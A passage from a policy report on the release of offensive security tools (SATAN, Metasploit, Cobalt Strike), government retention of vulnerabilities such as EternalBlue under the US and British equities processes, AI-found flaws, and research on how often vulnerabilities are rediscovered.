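But scanners did help attackers. In July, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a file-sharing system that SATAN checked for weaknesses, and said that programs to automate these attacks had become widespread. In September, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) described intruders scanning large blocks of addresses with ISS, an older free scanner, and taking full control of many of the machines they found. Neither summary mentions SATAN. In the incident records for 1989 to 1995, ISS appears 93 times and SATAN 21 times, but SATAN was public for less than nine months of that period. SATAN may have added little because attackers already had ISS, in which case its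 small effect does not show that public scanners are harmless.

The release also prompted some defensive work. The Energy Department's team wrote Courtney, a program that detected SATAN's scans. By 8 May IBM had compiled a list of settings and patches for each flaw that SATAN looked for. CIAC's *Protecting IBM AIX Systems Against SATAN* (1995) includes the list. Many of the patches were older than SATAN, so the release mostly led IBM to collect and publicise them. This does not mean that customers installed them.

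### Farmer's survey of 1996

In November and December 1996, Farmer ran SATAN against about 2,200 machines and published the results in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer 1996). He took most of the addresses from the web directory Yahoo, choosing banks, credit unions, federal agencies, newspapers and sex sites, and added a random group for comparison. He did not ask permission because, as he explains on the report's *lucky ones* page, he expected few replies, mostly from confident administrators or from people who would repair their machines before he looked.

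Farmer used a modest scan level, added some simple tests based on public knowledge, and broke into nothing. He marked a machine red if an intruder could get in with a few simple commands or a widely published program. One typical red mistake, in the set-up of a file-transfer service, would take a slow typist about 12 seconds to exploit. Yellow meant a less serious problem, or signs of a red one that he could not confirm without a more intrusive test. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, another page of the report, gives the results:

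| Type of site | Machines scanned | Red | Yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All chosen sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
| Random group | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

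Farmer calls these figures upper limits, whereas Venema thought they were probably too low (Garfinkel, 1996, *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*). Both can be right, because some of the problems Farmer flagged would have turned out harmless on a closer look, but SATAN could detect only widely known flaws. At the time, a bank's website was little more than an advertisement, so breaking into it would not have let anyone steal money.

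The survey counts somewhat against Farmer's own argument. Twenty months after SATAN gave every administrator a free way to find well-known flaws, nearly a third of these prominent sites were wide open to attack. Nobody had run the same test before SATAN's release in April 1995, so the figure might have been worse without it, but the release clearly did not lead to the widespread repairs Farmer had hoped for. Farmer's *Footnotes* reproduce a message from an administrator who said he had noticed the scan and blocked Farmer's address within ten minutes. He admitted that the machine was running an ancient version of sendmail that he should have upgraded long before.

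### Tools that break in

SATAN reported vulnerabilities but did not exploit them. In 2003 the American researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits with a common set of controls. If Metasploit had an exploit for Ferry, the invented file-transfer program from the start of this report, a user would select it, enter the network address of a hospital's machine, and choose a payload, the code that runs once the exploit has succeeded. The payload might open a command line on that machine. Moore separated exploits from payloads so that users could combine them freely, and people could now use both without knowing how to write them.

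Security staff use Metasploit to prove that a flaw matters. A manager who ignores a scanner's list of flaws may act after watching a tester take over the payroll server. Testers also use it to check whether a patch has worked, and students can learn for free on the same tool as professionals. Critics answer that attackers get the same benefits for free, and that it is harder to tell which group is behind an attack when many groups use the same tool.

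The best early evidence on automation comes from CERT/CC's incident records. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, in *Windows of Vulnerability*, followed three flaws and concluded that large numbers of break-ins came after somebody automated the attack, more than after the flaw merely became public. Many victims had not installed fixes that already existed. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, fitted a curve to the reports for flaws in three programs, phf, imap and bind:

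C = I + S × √M

C is the total number of reported incidents, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants fitted to each flaw. Because the total grows with the square root of time, new incidents are most frequent at the start, then become less frequent but don't stop. If I is close to zero, the total after four months is only twice the total after one. The worst time to release an easy exploit is therefore before most people have patched.

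This supports the claim that tools raise the ordinary level of attacks, but three flaws are a small sample, and people tend to automate attacks that already work well. Later statistics linking Metasploit modules to exploitation have the same selection problem. Metasploit's contributors prefer flaws worth exploiting, and sometimes add a module because attackers are already using the flaw.

### Litvak's map

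In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, studied whether real attackers used public attack code. He listed 129 open-source offensive tools, then searched malware samples and published investigations for signs of them. He found them throughout the criminal world and among government hackers, from the TrickBot gang to the espionage group DarkHotel. Attackers most often used code for hiding a program in another program's memory and for controlling a machine remotely. They rarely used the password stealers, perhaps because criminal forums already supplied good ones.

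This shows that serious attackers use public tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them, since a state agency can write its own. The method may also exaggerate the share of public code, because analysts can more easily recognise code they can download than code they have never seen. Still, Litvak noticed that attackers rarely adopted tools that took a lot of expertise to use, even powerful ones. That suggests they were saving effort, and that some would have attacked less if the tools had been harder to get. He proposed that developers make their tools more complicated, or leave unusual values in the code so that defenders can spot it.

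The public release of Mimikatz did harm, but it also made Microsoft fix a weakness it had dismissed. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy had told Microsoft that Windows kept recoverable passwords in memory. Microsoft replied that this was not a real flaw, since an intruder would already need control of the machine. Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to prove his point. Criminals and spies adopted it, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 used the same technique to spread through company networks. Microsoft changed Windows to stop keeping those passwords by default, and later added Credential Guard, which isolates other login secrets. These repairs took years, and the people attacked in the meantime had no say in the tool's release.

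Some firms try to reduce this harm by publishing the defence together with the attack. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* describes this practice at Endgame, a security firm that Elastic later bought.

### Cobalt Strike and the courts

Cobalt Strike comes closer to what Parker wanted. Raphael Mudge launched it in 2012 as a commercial tool for imitating a skilled intruder. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised machine, takes instructions from the operator and helps them move through the network. The seller screened customers and charged about $3,500 per user per year, and American export rules applied to sales abroad.

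Screening kept honest strangers from buying Cobalt Strike, but criminals pirated it anyway, as Farmer would have predicted. The security firm Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike and Metasploit accounted for about a quarter of the malicious control servers it identified in 2020, though some of those servers probably belonged to legitimate testers.

But a licence also gives a tool's owner grounds to sue over cracked copies. In March 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra, and Health-ISAC, a security group for healthcare organisations, got a New York federal court order allowing them to disrupt servers running such copies. Their case relied partly on copyright. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 the British police led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses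 linked to cracked copies to hosting companies, which shut down 593 of them.

Fortra announced in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. If the count is right, control after release can work much better than Farmer suggested. But the count comes from the program's seller and covers only that program. Microsoft reported in 2022 that attackers were turning to Sliver, a free alternative whose licence lets anyone copy it, so a fall in unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike does not necessarily mean fewer attacks.

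### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Most public attack code now sits on GitHub, a software-sharing site that Microsoft has owned since 2018. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched four vulnerabilities in its Exchange mail server that attackers were already using. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that combined two of them into an attack. GitHub removed it within hours, citing a rule against active exploits.

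Many researchers objected. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security firm TrustedSec, was appalled that Microsoft's subsidiary had removed code aimed at a Microsoft product when a patch was available. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero argued that nobody can share such work with professionals without also sharing it with attackers, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Marcus Hutchins, who had helped stop the WannaCry attack of 2017, defended the removal, pointing out that tens of thousands of Exchange servers were still unpatched.

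The removal probably didn't protect many of them. By 10 March the security firm ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups using the flaws, and several had started before the patch. Ransomware crews began using the flaws at about the same time as Jang's post. His code also needed corrections before it worked, and within days another researcher published a version that needed fewer. At most, the removal delayed some less capable attackers for a few days, but nobody measured whether it did.

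The episode did change GitHub's rules. Seven weeks later the company asked for comments on a new policy, which it adopted in final form in June. The policy dealt directly with the disputed point, so the link between the event and the rule is unusually clear. It expressly permits exploits and other dual-use code, meaning code that can be used for both defence and attack. GitHub may restrict such code when attackers are using the site to deliver it in a live campaign. The company should normally put the code behind a login first and remove it only as a last resort, and authors can appeal.

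GitHub's new wording avoids a problem with banning attack tools by what they do, since security products also hide their activity, encrypt their traffic and take control of machines. But GitHub now has to wait for an attack to begin before removing code. Under the new wording, it would have had little ground for removing Jang's code, because nobody had shown that attackers were downloading it from the site.

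## When may a government keep a vulnerability secret?

SATAN and Metasploit were deliberately published, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, meant to keep EternalBlue secret. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It let anyone who could reach a vulnerable machine's SMB service take complete control of the machine without a password, and without its user clicking on anything. In May 2017, former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had gathered extraordinary intelligence with it. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

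According to the Post, the agency told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, put the stolen tools online in batches.

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish a first batch of NSA tools, mostly for attacking firewalls | |
| January 2017 | The group advertises Windows tools for sale | |
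| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the SMB flaw | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine. After the first weekend, Europol, the European police agency, estimated 200,000 victims in 150 countries. Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, put the losses at about $4 billion, though other early estimates were in the hundreds of millions. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The health department later estimated that it led to 19,000 cancelled appointments and cost the health service £92 million. The American government blamed North Korea for the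 attack.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their data. The American and British governments say Russian military hackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed to Wired an official damage estimate of more than $10 billion. The White House has not published the calculation behind it. Figures for individual companies are firmer. Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping line Maersk up to $300 million.

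### Did the secrecy cause the damage?

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. He compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Defenders of the NSA reply that Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak and two months before the worm.

Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many victims had not installed it. The health service's technology body had told hospitals to install it in March and again in April. The security firm Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected machines it saw ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. But two months is a short time for a hospital to update its machines. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the fix, and newer machines would have come with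 it. Windows XP users would also have received it free, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. Instead, Microsoft released an XP patch to the public only once WannaCry was spreading.

Early disclosure would also have carried risks. In October 2008 Microsoft patched a different flaw in Windows networking. Within weeks a worm called Conficker was spreading through unpatched machines, and it eventually infected millions without using a leaked government tool. Disclosure in 2012 might have led to a similar worm that year. Its creators would have had to write their own exploit, whereas WannaCry's creators used the finished version of EternalBlue after it leaked. Writing such an exploit was hard. The Post reported that early versions of EternalBlue crashed so many target machines that staff nicknamed it EternalBluescreen.

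Secrecy and slow patching both contributed to WannaCry, but the theft of the exploit mattered at least as much as the secrecy. NotPetya is weaker evidence against keeping vulnerabilities secret, because it would have done serious damage in Ukraine even without EternalBlue. It also collected passwords from memory, as Mimikatz does, so a single unpatched machine could infect patched ones on the same network.

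The NSA could also have lost its secret without a theft, because using a tool can reveal it to an adversary. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used related NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an NSA attack it had observed.

### From a secret policy to Heartbleed

The United States already had a procedure for deciding whether to tell makers about such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. OODA Loop traces the process to a 2008 presidential directive, and officials settled the written policy in February 2010. The NSA had its own reasons to want such a procedure, since it also helps protect American military networks, which run much of the same software as its targets. *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel's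 article with the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey, reports that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the makers.

Michael Daniel, who ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later told Wired that agencies had not fully followed it before 2014. In December 2013, a review group that Obama had appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed and keep one secret only rarely, for a short time and for urgent intelligence. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a 2016 study by Healey and a class of graduate students, reports that disclosure became the default in January 2014. The public heard little about this until Heartbleed.

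Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A computer connected to a server could send a "heartbeat", a short piece of text along with its length, and the server would send the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

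The Heartbleed flaw became public on 7 April 2014. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years. The agency denied this on Twitter the same day. Nobody has since produced evidence against the denial, but it left open what the agency would have done if it had known. Route Fifty's *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?* (2014) highlights Daniel's answer that the government might have kept quiet.

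Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website, set out the questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw. He began with how widely the economy, critical infrastructure and the government itself used the software. The rest of the list, which Daniel said he wanted an agency to answer, runs roughly as follows:

- Does the flaw pose a significant risk if nobody patches it, and how much harm could a hostile state or criminals do with it?
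- Would the government notice if someone else were exploiting it?
- How badly does the government need the intelligence, and could it get it another way?
- Could an agency use the flaw briefly and then disclose it?
- How likely is someone else to find it?
- Can anyone patch it or otherwise reduce the danger?

Daniel described the process as "biased toward responsibly disclosing the vulnerability", but his list does not say how much weight each question should get. For EternalBlue, the first questions favour disclosure, because nearly every office in the world ran Windows, while the question about intelligence favours secrecy. Reasonable officials could therefore work through the whole list and disagree. Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called the statement admirable but thought the policy it implied fell short. The review group had wanted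 retention to be rare, whereas Daniel's post described weighing each case, starting from a preference for disclosure.

### What the charter of 2017 requires

On 15 November 2017 the Trump administration published a charter for the process. Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The White House cybersecurity coordinator directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat.

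Suppose an NSA analyst finds the flaw in Ferry, the invented file-transfer program that hospitals use, and the NSA wants to keep it.

1. The NSA submits the flaw to the secretariat as soon as practicable, with a description and a recommendation to keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. Homeland Security objects because of the hospitals.
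4. Experts from the two sides have seven business days to reach agreement.
5. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which meets at least once a month. It decides by consensus or, without one, by vote.
6. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council's system of committees, which leads up to the president.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells Ferry's maker within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed, public or otherwise harmless.

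The first four steps take up to 13 business days. A disputed flaw can also wait up to a month for the board, and notifying the maker adds a week and a half, so the process can take about two months without an appeal. The agencies can move faster if they learn that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

The board weighs four groups of considerations. The first covers defence, and expands on Daniel's questions about how much people use a product and how much damage an attack would do. The board considers whether attackers might "acquire" knowledge of the flaw as well as discover it, which covers theft. It also considers whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the help it would give attackers, who can study it. The second group concerns the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. The last two are more political, and concern what would happen to the government's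 relations with industry and with other countries if they learned that it had known about the flaw.

Besides telling the maker everything or nothing about a flaw, the board can let an agency use the flaw within limits, tell allied governments about it secretly, or give out advice on protection without describing it.

The charter exempts some flaws from the board's review, including weak configurations, the misuse of ordinary features, and products designed without security. A more important exemption covers flaws subject to agreements with outside partners, such as a seller's secrecy terms, and flaws involved in sensitive operations. The agency that holds such a flaw keeps its own record of it and reports it directly to the board's chair. The details are in a classified annex.

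### How much WannaCry had to do with it

Many accounts at the time linked the charter to the leaks. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described it as a response to calls for openness that had grown since the Shadow Brokers appeared. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* said it was partly motivated by criticism over attacks that used withheld flaws. The security firm Flashpoint (2017) connected it to WannaCry and NotPetya.

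But much of the review process was older than the attacks. After Heartbleed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued to obtain the government's policy. Officials released a redacted version of the 2010 text in January 2016, according to Ambastha's post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. That version already included a review board with the NSA as its secretariat. The White House statement, which Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*, gave the general danger from cyber threats as its starting point.

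The timing still suggests some connection between WannaCry and the revision. *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) reports that Rob Joyce, who had succeeded Daniel, said the White House had spent the previous few months reviewing the existing process. Those months came after WannaCry, so Joyce's remark does not show that the revision was under way before the attack. Early in the Trump administration, people familiar with the process had expected it to stay the same, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. WannaCry probably helped to get a revised version published in 2017, but it did not create the process.

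WannaCry is linked much more clearly to a bill that failed. On 17 May 2017, five days after the attack began, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act in both houses of Congress. The bill would have established the review board in law, made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair, and required regular reports to Congress. The White House could not then have abolished the board or changed its membership on its own. Neither house voted on the bill. Advocates had asked for such a law before WannaCry, so even here the attack mainly created an opportunity to propose it.

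### What the published numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The remaining 9% included flaws it kept secret and flaws that makers had fixed before the agency could tell them. The figure does not measure how long the agency kept flaws secret before disclosing them. Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the agency often used flaws for its own attacks first. A flaw like EternalBlue, which the NSA used for five years and disclosed after it was stolen, could count as disclosed.

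To get better numbers, Congress passed a law in December 2019 requiring annual reports on the process, including an unclassified part. The journalist Kim Zetter brought the first published count to wide attention in February 2025. According to that count, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public in 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of these for the first time that year. The other ten had been through the process earlier, which suggests that the board first kept them secret and then changed its mind.

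That is some evidence that the yearly review works. The report did not say how many flaws the government still held, how serious they were, or how long it had used the ten. It also did not count the flaws exempted from the board's review.

Healey's 2016 study estimated from interviews and public statements that the American stock of zero-days was probably in the dozens, with only a handful added each year. If the NSA's 91% disclosure rate applied to the 29 new flaws disclosed in 2023, the government would have kept about three others that year, which is consistent with Healey's estimate. But the percentage is old and covers only one agency, and officials supplied both numbers. Even a small stock can do great harm, as the EternalBlue exploit did.

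### Bought exploits and weak oversight

The most damaging criticism concerns the exemption for outside agreements. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor, reportedly about $900,000, to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw to the equities process because it had bought only the right to use the method and did not know the technical details. Healey concluded that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw, and that the NSA almost certainly should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws exposed in the Shadow Brokers' first leak.

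Some exemption for bought exploits is hard to avoid. A broker sells the same exploit to several customers and would stop selling to any customer that told the maker about the flaw. The FBI would then have fewer ways into phones, and the broker would still sell the flaws to others. But the exemption gives an agency a reason to buy exploits it might have found itself, and to know as little as possible about the ones it buys. The public also cannot tell whether bought exploits make up a small share of the government's supply or most of it.

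Others object that outsiders can check so little of the process. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Kenway and Garcia accept that the government sometimes has good reason to keep a zero-day secret, but find that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, wants a statute that makes coordinated disclosure the default, which agencies would have to follow and Congress could enforce. Another weakness is that the NSA, as the secretariat, handles the paperwork for decisions about its own tools, although it cannot outvote the other nine members of the board.

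The charter answered some complaints. New America's Open Technology Institute, which had long campaigned for reform, welcomed its release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) also welcomed it in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*. They called blanket secrecy about vulnerabilities antiquated and urged other governments to follow.

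### The practitioners' defence

Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit before he directed the process, argued when the charter came out that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Without such flaws, the government may have no way to spy on a foreign intelligence service that patches its machines and trains its staff. Daniel had similarly argued in 2014 that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or reveal worse flaws that an adversary is already using.

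Disclosure can also expose past operations. Once a flaw is public, a foreign government can search its stored network traffic for signs that the flaw was exploited and learn which of its machines the NSA had entered. The NSA may then lose access it gained with other tools.

It is less clear how often spies need a zero-day. In a talk in January 2016, Joyce said that his unit got into most networks through patience and known weaknesses, and that people overrated zero-days. This weakens the case for keeping a large stock of zero-days, but not the case for keeping a few for the hardest targets.

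Competition with China is another reason to keep vulnerabilities secret. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, treats zero-days as a strategic resource and asks whether the United States has the supply to fight China in cyberspace. If the United States promised to disclose every flaw it found, China could still keep its own finds secret. But a patch stops both countries from using a flaw, and Americans run at least as much vulnerable software as their rivals. Whether the United States gains by keeping a flaw secret depends on who else has it, which the officials making the decision may not know.

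Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Tait, who had worked for its British counterpart GCHQ, called the process broken in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016). They argued that it satisfied none of the interests it was supposed to balance and served mainly as thin public relations cover. They wrote before the charter, but publishing the rules does not answer their criticism, because outsiders still cannot see the decisions.

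### The British version

GCHQ published an account of its own process in November 2018. GCHQ too starts from the view that disclosure serves the national interest. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first and sends the harder cases to an Equity Board, chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. The centre's chief executive heads a committee above the board and can refer an exceptional case to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary. The board reviews retained flaws at least once a year.

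Britain's process has the advantage of being chaired by a defender, but that defender works for the spying agency. The American process gives votes to departments that have no spies of their own, such as Commerce. However, it has no equivalent of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance and can inspect how the British process works. Inspection by a judge is better than an internal report to the chair, though it has not given the public a running count of the flaws kept secret.

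The British exemptions from review cover flaws that an allied government has already considered, so a flaw the NSA shares with GCHQ may get no British review. They also cover flaws in products that the maker no longer supports. Telling a company about a flaw it will never fix does little good, but hospitals may still be running the product, as some were running Windows XP in 2017.

A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations has since recommended extending the process to other countries, as OODA Loop describes. Allies would then have to trust one another with their most valuable secrets, and more people would know each one.

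### Can the process cope with flaws that AI finds?

In September 2026 Daniel and Healey argued that the expected surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires the United States to change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations and to move beyond the equities process. Their argument carries some weight because Daniel ran the process and defended it in 2014, and Healey spent years trying to estimate what the government was keeping secret under it. The security company Rapid7 has also called for the process to be revised because of AI.

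AI is certainly finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. A ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August describes a Microsoft meeting about flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. In April alone, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, one of Microsoft's many products. The total is about six times the number of vulnerabilities the American government disclosed in all of 2023.

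But the equities board never sees the flaws that Microsoft finds in its own products. It will have many more flaws to review only if agencies search with AI models themselves, and they are starting to. In April, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to models from every American AI company. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers are working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on networks in China and Iran. If an agency can find hundreds of flaws a month, the board's ten departments cannot debate each one.

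Under the charter, a flaw reaches the board only when agencies disagree, so the NSA could recommend disclosing most of the flaws a model finds and argue only over the few it wants to keep secret. The delays occur in these disputed cases, which are also the dangerous ones. If Anthropic and the NSA found the same serious flaw in the same week, the company's new 30-day deadline could run out before the board had decided.

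Daniel's question about whether someone else will find the flaw also becomes more important, because a flaw is worth keeping secret only while others don't know about it. Rediscovery is hard to measure, and estimates of how often it happens differ widely, but if AI has made it common, a yearly review of retained flaws is far too slow. Monthly reviews would be closer to the pace of discovery. An automatic expiry date would go further, because an agency would have to justify keeping a flaw secret again instead of waiting for someone to object.

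The cryptographer Matthew Green expects police and spies to have fewer flaws to use if technology companies continuously search their own code with AI and patch what they find (summarised in Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Agencies might then see less point in hoarding flaws that will soon be useless, or they might hold on harder to the few that survive a thorough search by AI. Others would also be less likely to find those remaining flaws, so an agency could make a better case for keeping them secret than it could in 2014.

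This only works if makers fix what they find, and many cannot keep up. Mythos was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could patch them, according to discussion at the same meeting. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI discovery to favour defenders eventually but warns that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because users install patches slowly. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to patch against the SQL Slammer worm in January 2003. Healey thinks such widespread flaws may again become the main cause of incidents.

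A patch that few users install may mostly help attackers by revealing the flaw, which complicates the case for disclosing more. An official could argue that it is safer to keep a flaw secret when it affects equipment that owners hardly ever update. That argument assumes nobody else will find the flaw, which is the assumption AI has weakened most. It would also justify keeping almost any flaw in old equipment secret indefinitely. It would be better to tell operators how to shield the equipment without describing the flaw, a partial measure that the charter allows.

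The number of reports also makes disclosure harder in practice. A software maker with thousands of open reports may leave one from the government in the queue, and the report alone does not show that spies thought the flaw worth keeping secret. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a proposal for governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. In the United States, part of that work may fall to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found flaws that the White House created in 2026, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains.

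More reports would not change the exemption for outside agreements. That exemption mattered in 2016 because the FBI had bought a method from a contractor. An agency that now rents a model from an AI company, or hires a firm to run one, may also obtain vulnerabilities under a contract with secrecy terms. The contract and the classified annex determine whether the agency must submit those vulnerabilities to the board, so only insiders can know.

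## How likely is it that someone else will find the same flaw?

An agency that keeps a vulnerability secret and a researcher who gives a software maker 90 days to fix one are both betting that nobody else will find it. If they are right, secrecy does users little harm. But if a second person is likely to find the flaw within weeks, the agency is leaving its own country's machines open to attack and the researcher's deadline is too long.

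Different people do sometimes find the same flaw independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, which sat in OpenSSL for years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. Policy depends on how common such cases are. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials running an equities process in good faith would rarely vote to tell the maker. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that a high rate of rediscovery should lead governments to keep fewer flaws secret, or to examine more closely the ones they keep.

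### Rescorla, Ozment and the supply of flaws

An early attempt to estimate the rate came out of an argument, around 2005, over whether honest researchers should look for flaws at all. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the two choices open to someone who has just found one. If the finder reports it, attackers learn of it from the patch and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call that damage A. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless someone else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed the worst, that the second finder would be an attacker, who would use the flaw secretly for a while and do damage S before it became public and the other attacks followed anyway. If q is the probability of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only when

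q × (S + A) > A

Suppose the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 20. Reporting then reduces the expected damage only if q is above 100/120, or 83%. If the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, q has to be above 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage, because an attacker who uses a flaw widely soon reveals it.

To estimate q, Rescorla treated the search for flaws as a random draw from a pool. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people will find 50 of them during its life, each flaw has a 5% chance of being found. The estimate therefore depends on the size of the pool. If researchers were emptying it, they should find fewer new flaws as a program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in 1,391 flaws from a public database, and separately in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, but found only weak signs of one. On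 the most favourable reading, half the flaws would still be undiscovered after about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with a pool that was not shrinking at all, in which case q would be close to zero and publishing flaws would do more harm than good.

Rescorla acknowledged that the data were poor, but the assumption that flaws are found at random is a bigger weakness. In June 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that the flaws one expert finds are the ones other experts are likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

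A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* supplied some data. Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and checked the finders' own reports or wrote to them. At least 14 of the flaws, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. This was probably an undercount, because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw after the patch is out.

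Ozment also gave reasons why different people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone describes a new kind of mistake, many people look for it in the same popular products. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that handle images.

Ozment traced 39 flaws in version 2.2 of the OpenBSD operating system back to the dates when programmers had introduced and repaired them. Two statistical models fitted the data, and both suggested that the number of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, with about 11 left on one estimate and 4 on the other. Depletion was more likely to appear in OpenBSD than in most software, because its developers search their code unusually hard, and Ozment warned that models that assume no depletion might also fit the data. His larger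 2006 study with Stuart Schechter also found a decline, though it started later and was slower.

Ozment showed that Rescorla was wrong to treat rediscovery as negligible. But a rediscovery rate of 7.7% is far below 50% or 83%, so by Rescorla's reasoning it still didn't justify reporting every flaw. That reasoning leaves out the pressure that publication puts on software makers.

### RAND's private stockpile

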